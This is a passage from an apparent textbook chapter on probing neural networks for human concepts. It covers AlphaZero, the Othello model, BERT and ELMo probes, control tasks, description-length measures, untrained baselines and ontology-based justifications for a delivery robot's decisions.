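The train classifiers learned from labels that people had chosen. An agent that learns from reward has no such labels, and might solve its task with concepts quite unlike ours. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a good test because it learned entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A search procedure then uses these to examine lines of play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network, without the search.

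Labels are easy to get in chess because programmers have already written many of its concepts into conventional engines. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One function might return 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while another might score how freely the player's pieces can move. The team took many of these functions from the engine Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more. For most concepts, a program could then label about 100,000 training positions from human games and another 30,000 for testing.

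They used linear probes as mapping networks, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They scored concepts with a range of values by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and an accuracy of 95% scored 0.9.

The team trained a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 main layers, and repeated this for many versions of the network saved during a million steps of training. The scores for each concept form a grid that shows where in the network the concept becomes readable and when in training this begins.

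For many concepts, the scores stayed low in every layer until about training step 32,000, then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically increased from layer to layer and levelled off after about the tenth. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer preprint of the study, reports that even Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines many judgements, could be predicted from the tenth layer with an r² above 0.75 from step 64,000 onwards. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

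The score for whether the opponent could deliver checkmate in one move kept rising through the later layers, after the scores for some other concepts had levelled off. Whether this threat exists depends on a move the opponent has not yet played, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network calculates at least one move ahead without relying on the search.

Researchers also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the outcome from a weighted sum of human concepts, to see when each concept began to matter during training. Material (the value of the pieces each side has) and space gained weight first, by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility had no clear weight until after step 8,000, and their weights grew substantially only from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the relative weights of the pieces had settled near the values that beginners learn, with a queen worth far more than a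 pawn.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the study's authors, reached a similar view by looking at games between saved versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. In his judgment, the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely, while the version from step 32,000 evaluated it soundly. The later version won all 100 games between them. He thought the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety. His assessment connects the readings to actual play only loosely, because almost everything about the network was improving during the same period.

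### Why some chess concepts were hard to read

Some concepts scored poorly everywhere in AlphaZero, a few of them near zero. McGrath and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of these involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may not use this count, but the probes may also have failed to detect it. Pawns usually outnumber other pieces, so a probe may need activations from many squares to track them, and the penalty on weights discourages that.

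The preprint illustrates the problem with a hypothetical set of 64 units, one for each square. Each unit is active when the opponent's queen is on its square and can be captured, so together the units fully encode whether the queen can be captured. But a probe limited to a few weights will cover only the squares where the queen can most often be captured. It will miss captures on other squares and score below 1.

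A probe can also score poorly because the network's version of a concept differs from the one being tested. Stockfish's threat score combines facts about which pieces are under attack with a judgement about how serious each attack is. The probes predicted this score rather poorly but did well on simpler questions, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. AlphaZero may therefore detect much the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently.

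The probes' mistakes provide more direct evidence of such differences. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish follows exchanges to their end before it relies on a score, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth and can break off halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network accounts for the next capture. The probe's errors in these positions therefore probably came from a real difference between the two programs.

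Other concepts were readable in the middle of the network but not at the end. In well-trained versions, the scores for threats, material and the imbalance between the two sides' pieces peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate steps, then either discards them or encodes them in a form that a linear probe can't read. This resembles the redundancy explanation for long wagons, but McGrath and colleagues examined every layer of the chess network and could see the scores fall. An engineer who attaches mapping networks only to the last layers of the robot's controller could miss concepts that the controller computes in earlier layers and uses to reach its decision.

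### Smaller boards and other agents

AlphaZero needed computing power that few research groups have. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) applied the same method to two much smaller agents, which taught themselves chess on boards of 4 by 5 and 6 by 6 squares. They probed for four concepts: having more material, being able to capture the opponent's queen, a checkmate one move away, and being in check. No database of human games exists for such boards, so they collected half a million positions per concept from games between saved versions of their own agents.

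In the 4-by-5 agent, material advantage became readable first, followed by the threat to the queen after about 30 rounds of training and the possible checkmate after about 50. Being in check was only weakly readable throughout, although the agent learned to draw almost every game, which is the result of perfect play on that board. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected check to be easy to read, because a player in check may make only the moves that end it. They suspect the small board is responsible, since legal moves are much scarcer there relative to illegal ones, and the 6-by-6 agent did learn to represent check. Alternatively, the smaller agent may encode check in a way that linear probes cannot detect. In either case, an agent can perform a task well even when a concept that matters under the rules is hard to read from its network.

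Surprisingly, material advantage and a possible checkmate could be read from the 6-by-6 agent before it had played any training games. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and to its skip connections, which pass each layer's input forward alongside its output, so that information about the board survives even with random weights. Determining whether training contributed to a reading therefore requires a comparison with the untrained network.

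*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning taught it to play a board game. Whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether moves were legal were perfectly readable before and after training. Linear probes for a more demanding concept, the model's strategic situation, scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. A small non-linear probe scored somewhat higher, at 0.75 and 0.73, but also showed no improvement. AlphaZero started from random weights and had to develop its concepts during play, whereas a language model starts with much that it learned from text. Learning from reward can apparently change how such a model plays without making strategic concepts easier to read.

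### Starting from single neurons

All of these studies begin with a concept and look for it in the network. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) instead took one neuron at a time and searched for a logical formula that was true in the same situations in which the neuron was active. One of their agents played blackjack, and the other landed a simulated spacecraft using eight numbers for its position, speed, angle, rotation and contact with the ground.

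Turning a number such as altitude into a concept such as "low" requires choosing where "low" ends. Jiang and colleagues chose these boundaries using the agent's own estimates of future reward. Suppose these estimates are 2, 2, 10 and 10 for four situations in order of increasing altitude. The variance of the estimates is 16. The best cut is between the second and third situations, because it leaves no variance within either group. For the spacecraft, the procedure divided each continuous quantity into four ranges. The researchers could describe the ranges for vertical speed as fast descent, slow descent, hovering and ascent.

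The search then combined the ranges into formulas using "and", "or" and "not". It scored each formula by dividing the number of situations where the formula was true and the neuron was active by the number where at least one of these held. A perfect match scores 1. One neuron matched "left leg and right leg on the ground" with a score of 0.984. In the blackjack agent, another neuron matched hands worth 17 to 21 with a score of 0.92, and its activity favoured taking no more cards.

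Not all the formulas were this simple. The neuron with the highest reported score, 0.999, matched high altitude, or fast sideways motion, or moderate sideways speed or rotation with the right leg off the ground. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a detector of high-energy states. But the formula probably covers most of an ordinary flight, and a broad formula scores well on a neuron that is active most of the time. If a neuron is active in 95 of 100 situations, a formula that is always true scores 0.95. The researchers left out neurons active in fewer than 5% of situations but mention no upper limit.

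They also found that wider networks earned similar rewards, but their individual neurons matched the formulas less well, apparently because what the agent had learned was spread over more units. This was part of the reason they chose to analyse a small network, with 64 units in each layer. A camera-driven controller is much wider, which favours mapping networks that can combine many activations. Its inputs are also pixels rather than eight meaningful numbers, and dividing a pixel's brightness into four ranges would not produce a useful concept.

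### Small differences in definition

Whether a concept is readable can depend on how people define it. A well-known example is a language model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how Li and colleagues tried to read from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes made many errors, but probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. It seemed that either the model stored the board nonlinearly or the more powerful probes were computing it themselves.

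Later work by Nanda and colleagues pointed to a simpler explanation, that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), linear probes recover the board accurately when they classify discs this way.

The first probes struggled because they had to convert "mine" and "theirs" into black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and White is to move. This has the same either-or structure as the pavement blocked on one side only, which no single neuron can compute from one unit per side. A probe with an extra layer can do the conversion, and a linear probe succeeds when it is trained to predict "mine" or "theirs", the version of the concept that the network uses.

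The delivery robot's controller has to steer left or right and doesn't need compass directions, so "pedestrian on the left" might be easy to read while "pedestrian on the north side of the street" is hard. An engineer who tried only the second definition might conclude that the controller does not represent where pedestrians are. A failed reading is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, especially if the engineer has tried only one definition and one kind of mapping network.

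### Concepts that people have no name for

A network may also rely on patterns that nobody has described. In AlphaZero, the human concepts mostly stopped becoming easier to read after the middle layers, although about ten more layers follow before the network chooses a move. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

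Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for such concepts and tested whether people could learn them. In place of human labels, they used AlphaZero's own preferences. For a given position, AlphaZero's search compares many continuations and favours one. The researchers took the activations along the favoured continuation, z₁⁺, z₂⁺ and so on, and those along a weaker one, z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on. They then looked for a set of weights v that satisfied

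v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

with the sum of the weights' absolute values as small as possible. The product v · z is the same kind of weighted sum that a linear probe computes. The resulting v stands for something that is present more strongly in the plan AlphaZero prefers, and nobody has to say beforehand what it is. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many of these candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues required that a concept be teachable to another network. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, a requirement that removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they report, this worked better than training on random positions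 from AlphaZero's games. Next, they kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. This measures novelty only indirectly, because it compares how AlphaZero's network represents the games, not what players know.

The final test involved four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, one from 0 correct out of 12 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, their results rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

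The study had few players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied equally strange moves unrelated to the tested concepts would have helped to separate the effect of this encouragement from that of learning the concepts.

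Even the researchers had trouble saying what the concepts were. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and the researchers admit that it is not immediately clear what else these positions have in common.

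A mapping network trained on standard chess concepts could give correct readings of material, king safety and threats for that position, but none of them would identify the pattern that Schut and colleagues found. An explanation built from these readings would therefore describe the bishop's detour in terms that also fit the grandmaster's more ordinary move. Adding more labels for the same concepts would not help, because nobody knew to label the missing concept.

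## How much a successful reading proves

If a mapping network reads "pedestrian ahead" correctly from the delivery robot's controller in 95% of held-out images, the controller's activations contain information about pedestrians. The controller may also have put that information into an easily readable form, which would suggest that it learned something about pedestrians in training. But the mapping network may just as well have learned to compute the concept itself from image detail that happened to remain in the activations. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened.

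### Information and ease of reading

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of the images show a pedestrian ahead, someone who has seen nothing has exactly one bit of uncertainty about the concept C, so H(C) = 1. If the activations h then make that person 95% sure of the right answer every time, 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. The activations have supplied the other 0.71 bits, which is the mutual information:

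I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h)

The controller calculates h from the image x alone (or, if it has a memory, from all the images so far). Anyone who can predict C from h can therefore do equally well with x, by running the controller on it first. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(C; h) ≤ I(C; x)

No layer can hold more information about pedestrians than the camera image does. A layer that copied the pixels would hold all of that information without having learned anything, while a well-trained layer may hold less because the network can discard detail that doesn't affect driving.

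In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the inequality to BERT, a language network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. If no two sentences produce the same numbers, the numbers contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. So if probing is supposed to measure information, the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. Pimentel and colleagues suggested studying how easily the information can be extracted instead, and pointed out that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction.

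Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how much ease of extraction matters. They trained large probes to recover parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in 11 languages from BERT and from fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's numbers hold at least as much information, since they also identify the word. Yet the probes recovered more from BERT in only five of the languages. The researchers attribute this to limited training data, which left the probes unable to find all the information.

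Other researchers concluded from the inequality that probing needs a different measure. *Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that estimating mutual information is the wrong goal, because a network can make its input more usable without adding information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that processing can increase. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) uses V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of classifiers can extract.

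In the earlier example of a pavement blocked on one side only, the controller has one unit for each side. If all four combinations are equally common, the two units together hold one full bit about the concept. A single neuron reading them can extract none of it, because its loss is lowest when it answers 0.5 every time. If the controller's next layer contains the two intermediate neurons, a single neuron reading that layer can extract almost the whole bit. The layer adds no information but makes the existing information accessible to a single neuron. A three-layer mapping network could also read the concept perfectly from the two original units, but then the mapping network, not the controller, would have combined them.

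### Comparing with an untrained controller

To find out how much training contributed, the engineer can give a copy of the controller random weights and repeat the whole procedure on it, with the same images, labels and mapping network design. Whatever accuracy the copy allows must come from the images, the architecture and the mapping network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. If the engineer makes B random copies, and k of them allow readings at least as accurate as the trained controller does, then

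p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained controller, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the customary limit of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar problem with BERT. Linear probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the numbers that represent single words and remains after passing through random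 layers.

The comparison most relevant to controllers comes from *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which examines a policy trained to generate high-reward molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained policy and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and probes for molecular size and weight did slightly better on the untrained copy. But only the trained policy could produce high-reward molecules, so the paper concludes that these probes are insensitive to what training accomplished. Similarly, a robot's controller might learn a great deal about pedestrians while the mapping network still uses image information that was present before training.

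Another 2025 study, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify images using data with some wrong labels. A simple classifier reading the layers of untrained networks was more accurate than the trained networks, but only when more than 20% of the labels were wrong.

Some methods find much less in untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in raw units of language models. With random weights, none of 175 candidate features passed the discovery threshold in two of the three models, and 11 did in the third. A likely reason is that random weights scatter the traces of a concept over many units. A probe that combines thousands of activations can still recover them, but a search for individually readable units cannot.

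If mapping networks are clearly more accurate on the trained controller than on its random copies, training made the concept easier to read. But the mapping network may still perform the last step, for example by combining the controller's detectors for legs and for upright shapes into "pedestrian".

### Random labels and smaller mapping networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do without help from the network. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that every occurrence of "dog" might count as an adverb, and trained probes on a language network called ELMo to predict these labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

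| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real labels and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so its slight advantage on the real labels may reflect only its capacity. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Training it on fewer examples also improved selectivity, as did a well-chosen penalty on large weights. Dropout, which disables random units during training and was the most popular safeguard at the time, did not reliably help.

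A control task is harder to design for the robot than for text, because words recur and camera images almost never do. If each image had its own random label, no mapping network could beat 50% on new images, and the test would be useless. The engineer could instead give each stretch of pavement a random label and test on other images of the same stretches. High accuracy would show that the mapping network can recognise places and memorise their labels. Such memorisation is a real danger if pedestrians gather at the same crossings in the training and test footage.

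The engineer could also shuffle the real labels among images of the same place. Each place then keeps its share of pedestrian labels, but the labels no longer match the individual images. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on language models, where a probe could predict success from how far along a chain of reasoning the model was. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with labels shuffled within a position, so position alone does not explain their performance.

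Accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the mapping network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang used this dependence to compare layers of ELMo. Linear probes on the second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on the first, but 5.4 points more selective, so the first layer may only look better for parts of speech because individual words are easier to recognise there. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation at all, since people also memorise much of what they know about words.

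### Counting the effort

Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort it took to train a mapping network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends the first batch of labels in full, and both of them train the same mapping network on it. For the next batch, she needs to send only what the network fails to predict, so a label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After each batch, they retrain the network on everything sent so far.

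For example, 800 yes-or-no labels might be split into batches of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first batch takes 100 bits. For a concept that is easy to read, the network might give the correct labels a probability of 0.8 in the second batch, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 in the fourth, for a total of about 192 bits. For a harder concept, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95, for a total of about 377 bits, even though the network ends up equally good.

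In ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random labels and only 93.7% on the real parts of speech. By accuracy, then, the layer appears to represent the random labels better. The ranking reverses with description length, where shorter is better, at 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but none gave them a shorter description. They also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the lowest layer. Accuracy for parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length grew by half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

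A short description shows that a simple rule connects the activations with the concept, but the rule may not come from training. A concept such as "bright sky" would have a short description in almost any layer, including the pixels, so a comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

### Linear or non-linear mapping networks

Researchers disagree about how powerful a mapping network should be. Some favour a linear probe because, like the probe, each unit in the controller's next layer starts with a weighted sum, so anything the probe can read is available to that layer in one step. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) gives this ease of use as a reason to prefer linear probes. Hewitt and Liang found linear probes the most selective, even after tuning the larger ones. The larger probes often mislabelled the "Systems" in a company's name as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect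 that these probes had combined a sign of plurality with a sign of a proper name in a way that ELMo had not.

However, a network may encode a concept non-linearly, and a linear probe would miss it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, counts this as a drawback of concept activation vectors, a popular method that separates examples of a concept from other examples with a flat boundary. Hewitt and Liang's results on a harder task support this concern. When probes had to find which word each word depends on grammatically, the simplest design scored 89.0%, while designs with one and two hidden layers scored 92.3% and 93.9%. Pimentel and colleagues recommend always using the most accurate probe because it gives the closest estimate of the information present. In their framework, a probe learning the task is no different from the network encoding it.

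That recommendation is right for anyone who wants to know whether the information is there, but the engineer wants to know whether the controller has learned the concept. The most useful results for her question are a success with a simple mapping network and a failure with a powerful one. If a one-neuron mapping network reads "pedestrian ahead" far better from the trained controller than from its random copies, the controller has probably organised its activity around something close to pedestrians. If a large mapping network with plenty of labels fails, the information has probably been lost. Success with a large network and failure with a single neuron are both inconclusive. For instance, linear probes failed on the Othello model until researchers changed the definition of the concept.

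### What the trains experiments control for

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used small mapping networks, but the first layer of their three-layer design had 10 units, as many as the small probe that still scored 80.6% on random labels. Their best safeguard was to include concepts irrelevant to a classifier's task. If mapping networks could compute any concept from leftover image detail with 800 examples, they would have read the irrelevant concepts as accurately as the relevant ones, and generally they did not.

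De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare how accurately mapping networks read the same concept from classifiers trained for different tasks. A classifier trained for another task is only a partial substitute for an untrained one, because a concept can be relevant to every task. "Has a freight wagon" is relevant to all three train types, and mapping networks read it from each classifier with 94% to 97% accuracy. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report no untrained baseline, so their results don't show how much of that accuracy would remain with random weights.

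### Searching widely and finding too much

Testing more readings also produces more false findings. If the trained controller were no better than its random copies for any of the 198 mapping networks from the earlier exhaustive search, about ten would still pass a test with a 5% error rate. The engineer could correct for this by dividing the limit of 0.05 by 198, but would then need almost 4,000 random copies for each test, according to the p-value formula above.

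A less demanding approach limits the expected share of false findings among those the engineer keeps. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies it to features that an auxiliary network found in a language model without labels. With a limit of 10%, only 129 of 512 highly active candidates passed.

Even a single comparison can mislead if its error rate is higher than the tester believes. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tests probes that are supposed to find information in a model's activations beyond what its outputs reveal. The labels were generated so that the activations could add nothing, yet common ways of comparing probes reported an improvement in up to 19.8% of the evaluations.

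### Rare concepts

A mapping network that passes all these checks can still be wrong most of the times it reports a concept. Suppose it detects 95% of the images that show a child running towards the road (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those that don't (its specificity). If such a child appears in 1% of what the robot sees, 10,000 images contain 100 with the child and 9,900 without. The mapping network reports 95 of the former and 495 of the latter. Its precision, the share of reports that are true, is 95/590, or about 16%. In general, for a concept with frequency π,

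precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The same mapping network would have a precision of 95% on a balanced test set. Its output probabilities are misleading in the same way. An output of 0.9 from a mapping network trained on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. On the street the prior odds are 1 to 99 rather than even, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

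The mapping network would need a specificity of about 99.9% to reach a precision of 90%. A test set like the one for the trains could not confirm this, because it has only 500 examples that lack the concept, and a network with that specificity would average half a false positive on them. Taking readings only when the robot brakes hard would help more. If a running child caused a fifth of those stops, the original mapping network would have a precision of about 83%, assuming its error rates stayed the same.

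A high score on a common label can be misleading, because a baseline probe may score nearly as high. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and reports a separate score for each label. For the label "never", its probes reached 0.99 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, but a baseline probe reached 0.93.

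### When the robot leaves familiar streets

All of these figures apply only if the robot meets situations like those in the labelled sample. Suppose one unit of the controller is active when an upright figure is ahead and another when there are painted stripes, and in the sample pedestrians appear only at crossings and no crossing is empty. The two units are then always active together. With a bias of −2, a mapping network could give them weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. On every sample image, all three versions output 0.88 when a pedestrian is there and 0.12 when not, so they would score the same on any held-out test with similar images. But if a child steps out between parked vans, where there are no stripes, the three versions output 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12 respectively.

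*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term underspecification for cases where several explanations fit the data equally well but can diverge arbitrarily on new inputs. Räz traces the same problem to defining concepts by examples. If people collect pictures of aeroplanes, the network may respond to shiny tubes with horizontal bars instead.

Images of empty crossings and of people on unmarked streets help because they show one without the other, whereas more images like the existing ones don't. The engineer can also hold out a whole neighbourhood, or all the footage shot at night, and check how accurate the readings are on it. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* tests its probes this way, on molecules whose core structures did not occur in the training set. Such a test covers only the differences that someone thought to hold out, and the controller may steer the robot into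 situations that differ in other ways.

Unfamiliar conditions add a further difficulty because the labels describe the street rather than the controller. Suppose that in fog the controller fails to register a child. A mapping network that accurately reads the controller should then output "no pedestrian", which the held-out test will count as an error. A mapping network that detects the child itself, from traces of the image left in the activations, will be scored as correct. An operator would see "pedestrian ahead" on the screen while the robot drove on, and the reading would hide the failure it was supposed to reveal. Images in which the controller made a mistake are therefore especially valuable for testing, because the engineer can check whether the reading matches the street or the robot's behaviour. Even a match with the robot's behaviour would be a correlation, not proof that the controller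 uses the concept.

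## Turning concepts into reasons for a decision

An operator who sees "pedestrian ahead: yes; moving forward: yes; kerb on the right: no" next to a sudden stop still has to work out which of these readings are relevant to the braking, and how. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use a reasoning program to do this. It combines the readings with the ontology's rules and searches for a derivation of the network's output.

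### From readings to a justification

Each mapping network supplies one fact. If the network detects a long train in drawing i₁, the program adds LongTrain(i₁) to the ontology's list of facts. Otherwise, it adds the denial, ¬LongTrain(i₁). The denial must be explicit because ontologies of this kind treat a missing fact as unknown, not false.

Let T be the general rules, A any facts already in the ontology, A′ the facts from the mapping networks, and φ the statement that corresponds to the network's output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite define a justification for φ as a set J of rules and facts, drawn from T, A and A′, such that

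- J ⊨ φ (J entails φ)
- J′ ⊭ φ for every J′ ⊂ J (no smaller part of J entails φ)

The second condition is minimality, which keeps out anything the conclusion doesn't need.

In their published example, the type B classifier correctly recognises a train. Two rules matter:

- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain (type B trains are exactly the passenger trains and the long freight trains)
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain (long freight trains are exactly the trains that are both long and freight)

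We can infer from the classifier's answer and the rules alone that the train is a passenger train or a long freight train, but not which. The mapping networks then classify the train as long, as a freight train and as not a passenger train. To find a justification, a program can start with both rules and all three facts and try removing one item at a time. It can drop ¬PassengerTrain(i₁), because TypeB(i₁) still follows. If it drops LongTrain(i₁), FreightTrain(i₁) or either rule, the conclusion no longer follows, so those four items stay. In words, the train is long and is a freight train, so it is a long freight train, and all long freight trains are type B.

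An output can have several justifications. If the mapping networks had also detected a passenger train, that fact and the first rule alone would have justified the output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite searched for justifications with an existing algorithm, axiom pinpointing.

The program must derive the network's output without using it as a premise, so the search for a justification can fail. If the delivery robot brakes while every reading indicates a clear pavement, no justification exists. The engineer then knows that either a reading is wrong, the ontology lacks a rule, or the controller braked for something outside the ontology.

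### How often the justifications were correct

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran the procedure on 1,000 drawings for each classifier, all showing trains of the type it was trained to recognise. They used the mapping networks with reduced inputs, four per classifier.

| Classifier | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
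| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A justification counts as correct here if the mapping networks were right about every concept it uses, and incorrect if they wrongly reported any of those concepts as present or absent. When the program found no justification, either a reading was wrong or nobody had trained a mapping network for a concept the derivation needed.

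The "some correct" cases are awkward for a user, who gets at least one true and one false justification with no sign of which is which. Type A had the most such cases. Three of its four mapping networks were over 99% accurate, so most of the false justifications probably came from the fourth, "has a freight wagon", which was 92.6% accurate.

Each classifier is about 99% accurate, so it would misclassify only around ten of its 1,000 drawings. The results therefore provide little evidence about justifications for mistaken outputs, which are the outputs people most want explained.

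### How errors combine

A justification is reliable only if all its facts are right. If it uses three concepts, and each mapping network is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all three are right with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. With ten concepts, the probability falls to about 60%. For all three facts to be right 95% of the time, each mapping network would need to be about 98.3% accurate.

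The readings may not be independent, because they come from the same activations. Joint accuracy stays at 95% if fog makes all three mapping networks fail on the same images, and drops to 85% if they never fail on the same image. For three concepts, the figure that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case. Correlated errors are harder to notice, though, because the wrong readings may agree with one another.

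Rules with "or" differ because they can be satisfied in more than one way. A train that is both a passenger train and a long freight train qualifies as type B on either ground, so missing one concept may still leave a justification. However, the extra ground also adds a way for a false reading to produce a wrong justification.

### Uncertain and contradictory readings

A mapping network produces a probability, and treating 0.51 and 0.99 as the same fact loses information. Agafonov and Ponomarev's library keeps the probabilities and passes them to a reasoner called BUNDLE, which uses the DISPONTE approach to give each statement a probability of being true. The library then ranks the possible justifications by confidence.

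One of their examples concerns artificial images of shapes, where an image belongs to class C1 if it contains, among other possibilities, a star with an ellipse or a star with a hexagon. Suppose the readings are 0.9 for the star, 0.8 for the ellipse and 0.3 for the hexagon, and treat them as independent. The star-and-ellipse justification then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the star-and-hexagon one has 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. We can't add these to get the probability of C1, because both need the star. It is the chance of a star together with at least one of the other two shapes:

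0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.774

The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses, and mapping networks trained on balanced data overestimate the probability of rare concepts. A high rank also means only that the readings are likely to be right. Agafonov and Ponomarev say that the reasoning in their example confirms the network's prediction, which is fair if they mean that the reasoning led to the same answer as the network.

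Contradictory readings are worse than uncertain ones. Suppose the robot's mapping networks output both "pedestrian ahead" and "empty pavement", although a rule in the ontology excludes the combination. Because a contradiction entails every statement, the two readings and the rule would formally count as a justification for braking and also for speeding up.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention three known remedies but leave them outside the scope of their paper. Belief revision removes the fewest observations needed to make the rest consistent. Here it would drop one of the two readings, most naturally the less probable one. Paraconsistent reasoning keeps both but uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything. Abduction deals with missing readings by adding the fewest observations that would make the output follow.

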